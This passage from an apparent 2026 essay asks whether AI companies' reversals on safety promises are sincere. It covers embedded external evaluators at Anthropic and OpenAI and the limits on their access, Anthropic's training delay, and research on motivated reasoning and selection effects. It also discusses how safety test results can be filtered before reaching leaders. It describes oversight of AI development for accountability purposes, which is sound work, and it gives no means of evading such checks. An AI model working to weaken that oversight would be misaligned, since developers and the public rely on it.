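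Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also said pacing had been a "primary topic" at OpenAI for weeks. This claim has some support, because six days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Altman was therefore probably not just copying a competitor, but his agreement didn't require anything of OpenAI until it had to let the evaluators in.

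### What became of the evaluators

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that METR had started work. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organizations.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Six people, who publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions |
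| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records | Six people for four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

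The terms of METR's work at Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The terms for evaluators at OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful external testing requires the same access an employee has. OpenAI's program, announced seven weeks later, is a real concession but gives evaluators less access than that. Apollo's staff must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance, and none of the evaluators can read its internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new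 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI can't demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators (Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Korbak later called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It may have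 discovered how hard it is to protect trade secrets with outsiders inside the company. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the government, and didn't mention Altman's promise. If OpenAI still meant to keep the promise, it could have said so and given a date.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully delivered what was promised. Anthropic has come closer and had more reason to, since Amodei had proposed the idea.

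### Anthropic slows down alone

Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic went further on November 30. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it had postponed training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, without waiting for anyone else.

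Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for a change against interest among the year's pauses. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, so it was not a forced response like OpenAI's in August. Anthropic moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Competitors didn't stop, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. It also quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Someone who believed what Amodei wrote in September should have been willing to accept a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic accepted one here.

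Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the delay cost the company. It had sold shares to the public for the first time earlier that month, and they were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed. If the September essay had been only an advertisement for the listing, Amodei would have had less reason to delay training once the shares were sold. However, Anthropic had planned to start training in November, and it is unclear whether it decided on the delay before the listing and, if so, whether it told investors then. It may also have had ordinary reasons to wait, such as a shortage of chips.

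Anthropic's other new rule is less impressive. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make everyone wait much longer, 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the 14-day wait amounts to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour. He supposes that AI might need six more generations of models to become extremely dangerous. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Anthropic calls its rule an experiment and says it may lengthen the wait.

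In the new essay, Amodei also calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would know. A smaller test will come in January, when Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. By then, its competitors will have had two more months to catch up or pull ahead.

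### National rules and Brockman's donations

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9. That month its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company backed two bipartisan bills requiring independent audits (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Audits are milder than the prior approval Altman warned the Senate about in 2025, so the two positions aren't strictly incompatible. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favors regulation, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts.

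OpenAI may now be convinced that audits are necessary and want a single national standard, or it may hope for a national law that overrides stricter state laws. Its response to a bill that let states set stricter rules would help show which. Amodei has said he wants such a bill, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. The second request would be surprising from someone who only wanted legal cover, but neither it nor his proposed tax on AI companies has cost Anthropic anything yet.

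Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for frontier laboratories protect incumbents. That is a serious objection to expensive audits, but it applies less well to Amodei's waiting period, which would restrict whichever company had just built the best model and give its competitors time to catch up.

Greg Brockman's change is easier to explain. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. In June he told colleagues in a Slack message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that he felt terrible about how much the fund distracted them. By the end of September he had given $25 million and reportedly would not give the rest.

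The message predates the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused the decision. Brockman also didn't say that he had come to favor regulation. He stopped paying for a cause that was embarrassing his company and kept $25 million, so the decision is poor evidence that his beliefs changed. A donation to candidates who support regulation would be much better evidence.

### What employees said

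Employees of many AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei linked to in his September essay. Slower progress could reduce the value of their shares, but the expected loss from signing is small even for someone with a large holding. If an employee has $10 million in shares and thinks her signature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of halving their value, her expected loss is $5,000. The range of employers makes it unlikely that the letter was one company's marketing, though a slowdown that bound all of them might protect everyone's shares.

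Other employees risked more. Yildirim reports that by July, OpenAI staff had given more than $200,000 to a fund opposing the one that Brockman supported. According to NDTV, Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested and said of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly". Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, stayed but publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Two months before the company's listing, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

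This shows that owning shares doesn't stop everyone from reaching or expressing an unwelcome conclusion, though it doesn't show that their forecasts are right. People who joined Anthropic because they feared AI already held much of this view, so their statements are weaker evidence of a change of mind than Pachocki's would be if he had once been less worried.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In late February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on limits to the military's use of Claude, including for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk", while OpenAI made its own deal, according to Goldman (2026) in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. Anthropic stood to lose government work, and possibly customers who also supply the military.

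The armed forces were using Claude in a targeting system during operations in Iran, so Anthropic was not refusing all military work. The refusal also did little visible immediate damage to the company. In early March, Goldman reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $19 billion, up 36 percent in two weeks, partly because of demand for its coding models. The company may also have gained admirers among the people it wanted to hire. But it could not have counted on any of this when it refused.

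Anthropic's refusal to yield to the Pentagon's threat suggests that its belief about autonomous weapons did not simply depend on revenue. The threat was not evidence about whether those weapons are safe, so an honest belief on that question should have survived it, while one that depended on revenue might have given way. The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic changes its mind when the evidence changes, because people who never change their minds would also have refused. A change against its own interest would test that, because the company would have to accept evidence it had an interest in ignoring.

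Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause in the same week. The same leaders risked a government contract for one principle and gave up another that might have stopped their main business. They may have thought the first principle was sound and the second, as Karnofsky argued, was a mistake. The two decisions also fit a company that will accept losses for its principles, but only up to a limit.

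## How sincere beliefs come to follow an organization's interests

Many of the leaders who reversed themselves probably believed the reasons they gave, yet those reasons tended to suit their companies. This is partly because of how individuals search for evidence, argue and remember. A company's view can also change without anyone reasoning badly, as different people join, are promoted and leave.

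### Looking harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence

People who want to reach a conclusion search for support, as Kunda described, and they also examine unwelcome evidence more critically. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it called the risks serious. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably knew as much about caffeine. These two findings make it harder to attribute the result to what the heavy consumers already believed.

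People can read carefully and still show this bias. In a later experiment by Kunda and B. R. Sherman, people read a detailed study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Those with a reason to dislike its conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated them as less sound. But they could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, so they had evidently paid attention.

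Kunda also reviews a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters crime. Each side found more fault with the study it disagreed with. But when people had read only one study and had not yet seen a list of criticisms, both sides moved toward its conclusion. Kunda infers that people accept unwelcome evidence unless they can refute it. An AI company employs hundreds of people who are good at finding flaws in studies, so its leaders can nearly always get a refutation when they want one.

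Taking the job may itself create a motive to change one's beliefs. In other experiments that Kunda discusses, people changed their attitudes to match something they had done, but only if they had acted freely and could have foreseen bad consequences. The effect disappeared when the experimenters gave them another way to avoid feeling foolish. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and chooses to build it is in a similar position. She can avoid feeling foolish by deciding that the danger is smaller than she thought, or that her employer is the safest place for the work.

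### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

Executives spend much of their time persuading investors, recruits and governments, and people who argue for a position tend to persuade themselves too. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, using a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver. As Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without one.

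Some people learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, while others learned it only after they had read the testimony and made their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles before reading more often failed to settle. The experimenters assigned roles at random, so the difference can't have come from what the two sides already believed. They had expected this result because they thought it was easier for people to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made.

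The effect may be much smaller than the original experiment suggested. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than before, and a Bayesian comparison of the two studies favored the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful. That seems generous, although they did find that the effect worked entirely through how people weighed the legal arguments, as the theory predicts.

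Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a way to reduce self-serving bias. They gave 98 MBA students the same lawsuit to negotiate in pairs, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case first. Only 4 percent of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. The average gap between the two sides' guesses of what the judge would award was about $4,700 in the pairs that made lists and $21,800 in the rest. With only 49 pairs, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. In earlier experiments, the same researchers had told people about the bias, and this changed nothing. People expected their opponents to be biased and seemed to think they were immune. An executive who says she is aware of motivated reasoning therefore offers little reassurance, and a dated list of the best arguments against her decision would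 offer more.

Experienced debaters also persuade themselves. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where the organizers assign sides at random. Debaters became more confident in the position they had to defend, and their beliefs about the relevant facts moved toward it. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after debaters had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

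Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to be enough either. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment in which Simon, Stenstrom and Read asked people to investigate a cheating case for a university or for the accused student. The investigators were told to be objective, but their judgments still leaned toward the side they worked for.

### Auditors who work for the company they judge

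Like a company's safety staff, auditors have to judge the organization that pays them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five ambiguous accounting problems to 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American firms. They asked half to imagine that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the second. The first group's own valuations also leaned toward the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

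These auditors had reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But the employer was imaginary and paid them nothing. If the result is taken at face value, working for the company changed about 8 decisions in 100. A bias that size could decide a close call about whether a model is safe enough to release, but it would rarely reverse a clear no.

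Moore and colleagues also tested whether people believe their own biased estimates. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company and an agent for each side. The agents first gave public estimates of the company's value, then private ones that only the experimenter would see. They could earn $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's. The private estimates also favored the agents' clients, so Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed what they had said in public.

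### Forgetting bad news

Memory can also bring beliefs into line with interests, though more slowly. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators remembered more of the information that favored their own side. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people feedback on how they had done on an intelligence test. Good news had a lasting effect on what they believed about themselves, but much of the effect of bad news had faded a month later, and they recalled bad news less well. Paying people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias.

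If leaders remember safety tests in the same way, an alarming result that they considered honestly in March could have little influence on a decision in June, even if nobody suppressed it. This is one reason to write down, at the time, what a result implies for later decisions.

### How far the experiments apply to executives

Executives have more experience than students and lose more from their mistakes, but Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience helps much. To learn from it, a litigant would have to repeatedly do worse in court than she expected and blame her own judgment rather than unfair judges. They cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and people who negotiate teachers' contracts may also have the bias.

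*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews evidence from real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked both sides which other districts were comparable to theirs, and each side tended to name districts that favored its own position. An AI company can likewise call its safeguards strong by comparing itself with its least careful competitor. Autor points out that the study wasn't an experiment, and that negotiators may have chosen their comparisons strategically without believing in them.

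Not every professional shows the bias. *No self‐serving bias in therapists' evaluations of clients' premature treatment termination* describes an attempt to repeat a 2010 finding about how therapists explain why clients quit early. About 90 participants judged such cases much the same way whether the client was supposedly their own or another therapist's. A study of that size could miss a small bias, but the result is a reason not to assume that all professionals fool themselves about their work. Individuals may also differ, so an average tendency is weak evidence about any particular chief executive. Stark and Milyavsky note that lawyers and law students make self-serving judgments "on average", and they recruited 468 law students to test whether people who dislike ambiguity are more prone to such judgments.

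A founder's role also differs from that of the participants in the experiments. Spamann (2024) cites the argument that being a party to a dispute and advocating for one may trigger different psychological processes. A founder with shares does both, and has done so for years, while the participants held their roles for half an hour. This might make her bias stronger. But her beliefs may have come before her company, a possibility that random assignment removes from the experiments.

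The bias probably also depends on the subject. An executive who overestimates demand for a product finds out within months and loses money. If she underestimates the chance of a catastrophe, she may not find out for years, and most of the harm would fall on other people. She therefore has much less reason to be accurate about rare disasters than about sales, so her skill at forecasting revenue is no guide to her judgment of those risks.

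The experiments suggest that leaders are probably modestly biased in close decisions, especially when they know what their company needs before they see the evidence. They aren't enough to conclude that a leader believes something only because it benefits the company.

### Who joins, who rises and who leaves

A company's view can also change as people join and leave, even if no employee changes their mind. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organizations grow more uniform because people apply where they expect to fit in, managers hire those who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave.

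Suppose Tarn, the fictional company from earlier examples, has 100 employees. Half think it should slow down and half think it should carry on. Each year, 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second leave. The last column shows what happens if Tarn replaces everyone who leaves, hiring equal numbers from each group.

| After | Want to slow down | Want to carry on | Share who want to carry on | Share with balanced hiring |
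|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 35 | 45 | 56% | 55% |
| 2 years | 25 | 41 | 62% | 59% |
| 3 years | 17 | 36 | 68% | 62% |

After three years without hiring, the staff have gone from evenly split to about two to one in favor of carrying on, though nobody has changed their mind. Hiring equally from both sides slows the shift but doesn't stop it, and the share who want to carry on would eventually settle at 75 percent. Equal hiring is also unlikely, because people who think Tarn is moving too fast have less reason to apply. If three-quarters of recruits want to carry on, 73 percent of the staff will hold that view after three years.

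Promotion can add to the effect. Managers tend to trust the judgment of people who agree with them. If Tarn's leaders promote only from the 53 or so original employees who remain, and those who want to carry on are twice as likely to be promoted as the others, about 81 percent of the new managers will want to carry on. Managers also have more say than other employees in what the company does, so its policy could shift further than the opinions of its staff.

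The new majority at Tarn is no evidence that carrying on is wise, because the employees may have learned nothing about the risks. An outsider who surveyed them at the beginning and end might think they had. Employees can make the same mistake, becoming more confident because most of their colleagues agree with them, without allowing for the people who disagreed and left.

### When colleagues' pay depends on the same belief

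Company shares give the employees who stay a common interest in good news. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou used a mathematical model to show how that interest can lead to shared denial. People in his model dislike expecting bad outcomes, so they are sometimes tempted to ignore warnings. How tempted they are depends on what their colleagues do.

Suppose an employee with $1 million in Tarn shares hears of a serious flaw in its product. She expects to lose $100,000 if her colleagues face the problem and fix it, but $600,000 if they ignore it, and she can do nothing about that larger loss. The truth is much more painful when her colleagues are ignoring it, and facing it alone helps her little unless she can sell her shares or leave. Each colleague who ignores the flaw therefore gives her more reason to ignore it too. The effect reverses when a colleague's optimism helps her,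 for example by making him work harder on a sound project, because the truth is then less painful to face.

The model shows that denial can spread this way, but not that it has at any AI company. Brockman's stake is the largest mentioned here, but many ordinary employees own shares too, so the financial conditions exist. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board that had removed Altman resigned. They were then expecting a chance to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. But the board had barely explained its decision, and many employees liked Altman or felt pressure to sign. Their near-unanimity is consistent with a shared financial interest, but it doesn't show that this interest changed what anyone believed.

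Equity can also slow the sorting of staff by belief, because an employee who disagrees with her company may stay until her shares vest. But staying gives her a few more years to talk herself out of the disagreement.

### Depending on the company's own information

Even a rational employee can reach a wrong conclusion if the evidence reaching her is selective. People at an AI company learn about its risks largely from tests that their colleagues design, run and summarize. Suppose five test results are reassuring and five are worrying. The results go through two layers of managers, and each layer passes on all the reassuring results it receives but only 60 percent of the worrying ones, perhaps because worrying results more often look preliminary. On average the chief executive sees five reassuring results and 1.8 worrying ones, so about 74 percent of the results she sees are reassuring, compared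 with half of all the results. If she doesn't know about the filtering, she can update correctly on everything she sees and still be too confident about safety.

Karnofsky describes pressure on Anthropic's staff to find that no model had crossed a threshold. Such filtering could occur under those conditions, though he saw no unreasonable judgments. Outside evaluators can help if they see the original results. Kunda reports that people who expected to justify their judgments to others were less biased, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. A safety team that knows from the start that METR will read its work should therefore judge more carefully than one that hears about the review after writing its conclusions.

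### Departures from AI companies

OpenAI has lost several groups of people who worried about its direction. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, both resigned. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to products, and then joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly.

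Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticizing OpenAI, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. The company dropped the terms after reporters published them. Such an agreement makes a company look more united than it was by affecting which former employees the public hears from, without changing what anyone believes.

These departures probably made OpenAI's remaining staff less worried on average, but they explain little about its reversal on openness. OpenAI began selling GPT-3 before Anthropic's founders left, and it stopped publishing its methods more than a year before Leike resigned. The departures also didn't necessarily remove advocates of openness, since Anthropic keeps its leading models closed. Selection may better explain later decisions, such as introducing ads, though people who resigned over superhuman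 AI may not have had strong views on advertising.

Anthropic gained some of the people OpenAI lost, and its hiring also selects for certain views. Someone who thinks no company should build very powerful AI is unlikely to apply to one that does, however careful it is. Anthropic's staff can therefore disagree about how dangerous AI is while mostly agreeing that Anthropic should build it, and that agreement is poor evidence that they are right. New arrivals may also have mattered more than departures when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, since Karnofsky, who had joined the company, had a part in that change.

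The 2026 departures are harder to interpret. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits the selection account well, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees fits it only if their views were part of the reason.

Nobody has published departure rates for employees with different beliefs, so there are no real-world figures to compare with Tarn's 30 and 10 percent. Famous resignations can also make the effect of departures look larger than it is. If ten worried people leave a company of 1,000, the balance of opinion hardly changes, unless those ten had unusual influence.

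### Open dissent and ordinary reasons for leaving

People at these companies disagree in public more than we would expect if they simply conformed. Examples include the employees' letter, the donations by OpenAI's staff against Brockman's political fund, and Thomas's criticism of how Anthropic's staff had described the company's commitments.

Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science and publicly shares Coxon's fears, so the company has clearly not filtered out alarmed people. But this counter-evidence is limited, because an alarmed person can consistently work there if he believes that Anthropic lowers the risk. Selection should most strongly filter out people who believe the company makes things worse, since it is hard to keep working there while believing that. It would therefore be more surprising to find employees dissenting on that point than on the size of the danger.

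Many people also leave for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about AI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August 2024, said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to technical work. He denied leaving over a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He may have said this out of politeness, but others have left to start companies, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers away from OpenAI with very large pay packages. If both camps at Tarn lost 20 percent of their members a year for reasons like these, about 26 people would remain in each after three years and the split would still be even. Departures for higher pay could even work against the company's financial interest by removing the employees who cared most about money.

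A company could learn much about why its staff's views had shifted by asking them the same questions every year and recording who left. If the average answer changed but the people who stayed gave the same answers as before, hiring and departures caused the shift. If the people who stayed changed their answers, they changed their minds, though the survey alone couldn't show whether evidence or interest had persuaded them.

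## Whether sincerity matters for holding leaders to account

A leader who has talked herself into a convenient belief can truthfully say that she meant every word. People disagree about how much her sincerity should count in her favor. Some think any judgment that ignores it is unfair. Others think it makes little difference, because the people who trusted her are no better off. A third view, dating from the 19th century, is that she may be to blame for the sincere belief itself.

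### Why sincerity might matter

We usually blame people according to what they believed and intended as well as what they did. Fritz, in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, compares priests who have lost their faith. One, a character in a novella by Miguel de Unamuno, keeps serving his village out of compassion and may not be a hypocrite, while another, who stays because the position is comfortable, clearly is. Both act exactly like a priest who still believes, so we can't tell the three apart without knowing their beliefs and motives. People seem to punish insincerity as well as harm. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* cites several studies in which people condemned the same wrongdoing more severely when it seemed hypocritical.

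Knowing whether a leader was sincere also helps predict what they will do next. Suppose the board of Tarn, the fictional company that stopped publishing its safety test results, could find out why its chief executive changed the policy. If she lied, she will probably lie again when it benefits her, and the board should replace her. If she fooled herself, the board could make her list the best arguments against her decisions before she makes them, which greatly reduced bias in Babcock and colleagues' experiment with negotiators. If she changed her mind because of the evidence, punishing her would teach other executives to ignore evidence.

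### Why it might not

Suppose a hospital bought Tarn's model because Tarn published the model's failures, so the hospital didn't have to run its own tests. Now that Tarn has stopped publishing them, the hospital must spend $200,000 a year on testing, whether the chief executive honestly changed her mind, fooled herself or lied. Someone who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause is in a similar position.

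Motives are also hard to check. Fritz cites a 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo, which found that people correctly judge whether someone is lying only about 54 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Bond and DePaulo cautioned that the experiments removed clues people use in ordinary life, such as what the speaker stands to gain. But most people know the head of an AI company only from interviews, and detecting self-deception is harder than spotting a lie. Even her private papers may not show whether she reasoned well or fooled herself. If accountability depended on motive, leaders who are good at deceiving themselves would often escape it.

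The hospital's bill is a good reason for Tarn to help its customers, but it doesn't prove that Tarn acted wrongly. If the contract said that publication could end at any time, the hospital took a known risk. The bill also doesn't help the board decide whether to keep the chief executive. So the two sides are partly answering different questions. Sincerity matters when judging a leader and predicting what they will do, but what the company owes its customers depends on how they relied on it.

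### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. Others have suggested that it may not be seaworthy, and he wonders whether to pay for an expensive overhaul. Then he tells himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. He feels no worry as he watches the ship leave. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

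Clifford accepts that the owner sincerely believed in his ship but still holds him guilty of the deaths, because what he knew about it gave him "no right to believe" that it was safe. The owner convinced himself by stifling his doubts when he should have investigated them. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, and the only difference would have been that nobody found out.

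On this view, we can judge an AI company's leaders before we know whether their decisions end in disaster. For example, before releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI looked for misuse and published results that counted against release as well as for it. Its belief that release was acceptable was therefore justified, and would have been even if someone had later used the model to do harm.

Altman's announcement about erotica in October 2025 looks worse. He was confident that OpenAI could keep minors out, but at one point its age-prediction system mistook many minors for adults. If Altman knew of these errors when he spoke, he had little right to be confident, however sincere he was. It is unclear from the reports when OpenAI measured them. OpenAI later shelved the product, but on Clifford's account this wouldn't excuse an unjustified belief.

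The comparison with the shipowner is imperfect because Clifford holds the owner responsible for "knowingly and willingly" talking himself into his belief, whereas Kunda found that people who reason from a motive usually don't notice. It is harder to blame someone for a bias she doesn't notice. But an executive can know that people in her position tend to be biased, and she is responsible for whether she takes precautions.

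The shipowner could also have had his ship inspected, while an AI company may have no test that shows whether its next model is dangerous. Clifford allows for such cases, since he thinks we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't yet justify belief. So a leader who has to decide under uncertainty may take a risk, but she should call it a risk and not claim to have learned that the model is safe.

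Clifford also considers the objection that only actions can be wrong, since the owner could have remained certain and had the ship examined anyway. He agrees that certainty doesn't remove the duty to investigate. But he argues that someone who already holds a belief, or wants to, can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. If he is right, a company's leaders shouldn't be the only people who check the evidence for their own reversal.

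The same standard applies to critics. In Clifford's second example, campaigners on an island accuse members of a religious minority of stealing children. A commission finds the accused innocent, on evidence the campaigners could easily have found. The campaigners were sincere, but the islanders stopped regarding them as honorable. A critic who calls a reversal dishonest just because it was profitable, without checking the company's evidence, makes a similar mistake.

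### What courts and regulators look for

A promise can be fraudulent if the speaker never intended to keep it, and California's Civil Code lists such a promise as a form of deceit. Only the speaker's intention when making the promise counts, so breaking a sincere promise later isn't fraud, even if it's done for money. This is why Brockman's journal was relevant to Musk's fraud claim, though the jury never considered that claim.

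A company can also break the law by stating an opinion it sincerely holds. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) concerned a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. In its registration statement, which a company must file before selling shares to the public, Omnicare wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued Omnicare under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which doesn't require investors to prove an intent to deceive.

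The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A stated opinion does count as one if the speaker doesn't hold it or supports it with a false factual claim. In the Court's example, a chief executive says she believes her televisions have the highest resolution because they use a patented technology. If there is no such technology, she has made a false statement even if her belief about the resolution is sincere.

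An opinion can also mislead by what it omits. If a company says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, investors may reasonably assume that it has better grounds than it does. The company could then be liable even if its belief was honest. But it doesn't have to disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer didn't, omitting his disagreement wouldn't make the opinion misleading. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone.

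This is close to Clifford's standard but easier to satisfy. A company can state a poorly supported opinion if it discloses how weak the support is. The Court also wouldn't hold an executive liable under Section 11 for an opinion she believed was false if it turned out to be true, whereas Clifford thinks a lucky outcome changes nothing.

State of mind matters less in consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the commission's long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice, whatever the company intended.

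*California SB 53* (2025) prohibits companies that develop the most capable AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law makes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Sincerity alone, like the shipowner's, would therefore not be enough for a leader to use the exception.

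An analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists that exception among the changes that narrowed the bill. Another change cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every 11 minutes in the June quarter of 2026.

| Law | Whether sincerity protects the speaker | What it could reach when a company drops a promise openly |
|---|---|---|
| Promissory fraud | Yes, if she meant to keep the promise when she made it | The original promise, if she never meant to keep it |
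| Section 11 | Not if the statement implies an inquiry she didn't make | Reasons and opinions in a registration statement |
| Consumer protection | No | Claims that misled customers into buying |
| SB 53 | Only if the statement was also reasonable | False reasons that concern catastrophic risk |

None of these laws prohibits the reversal itself. If Tarn announces that it will stop publishing because publication costs too much, and that is its real reason, it has told the truth. Its reasons for an earlier promise and the way it sold its products could still get it into legal trouble. But unless a contract or another law binds the company, the main penalty for an honest announcement is harm to its reputation.

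### How audiences judge a change of moral position

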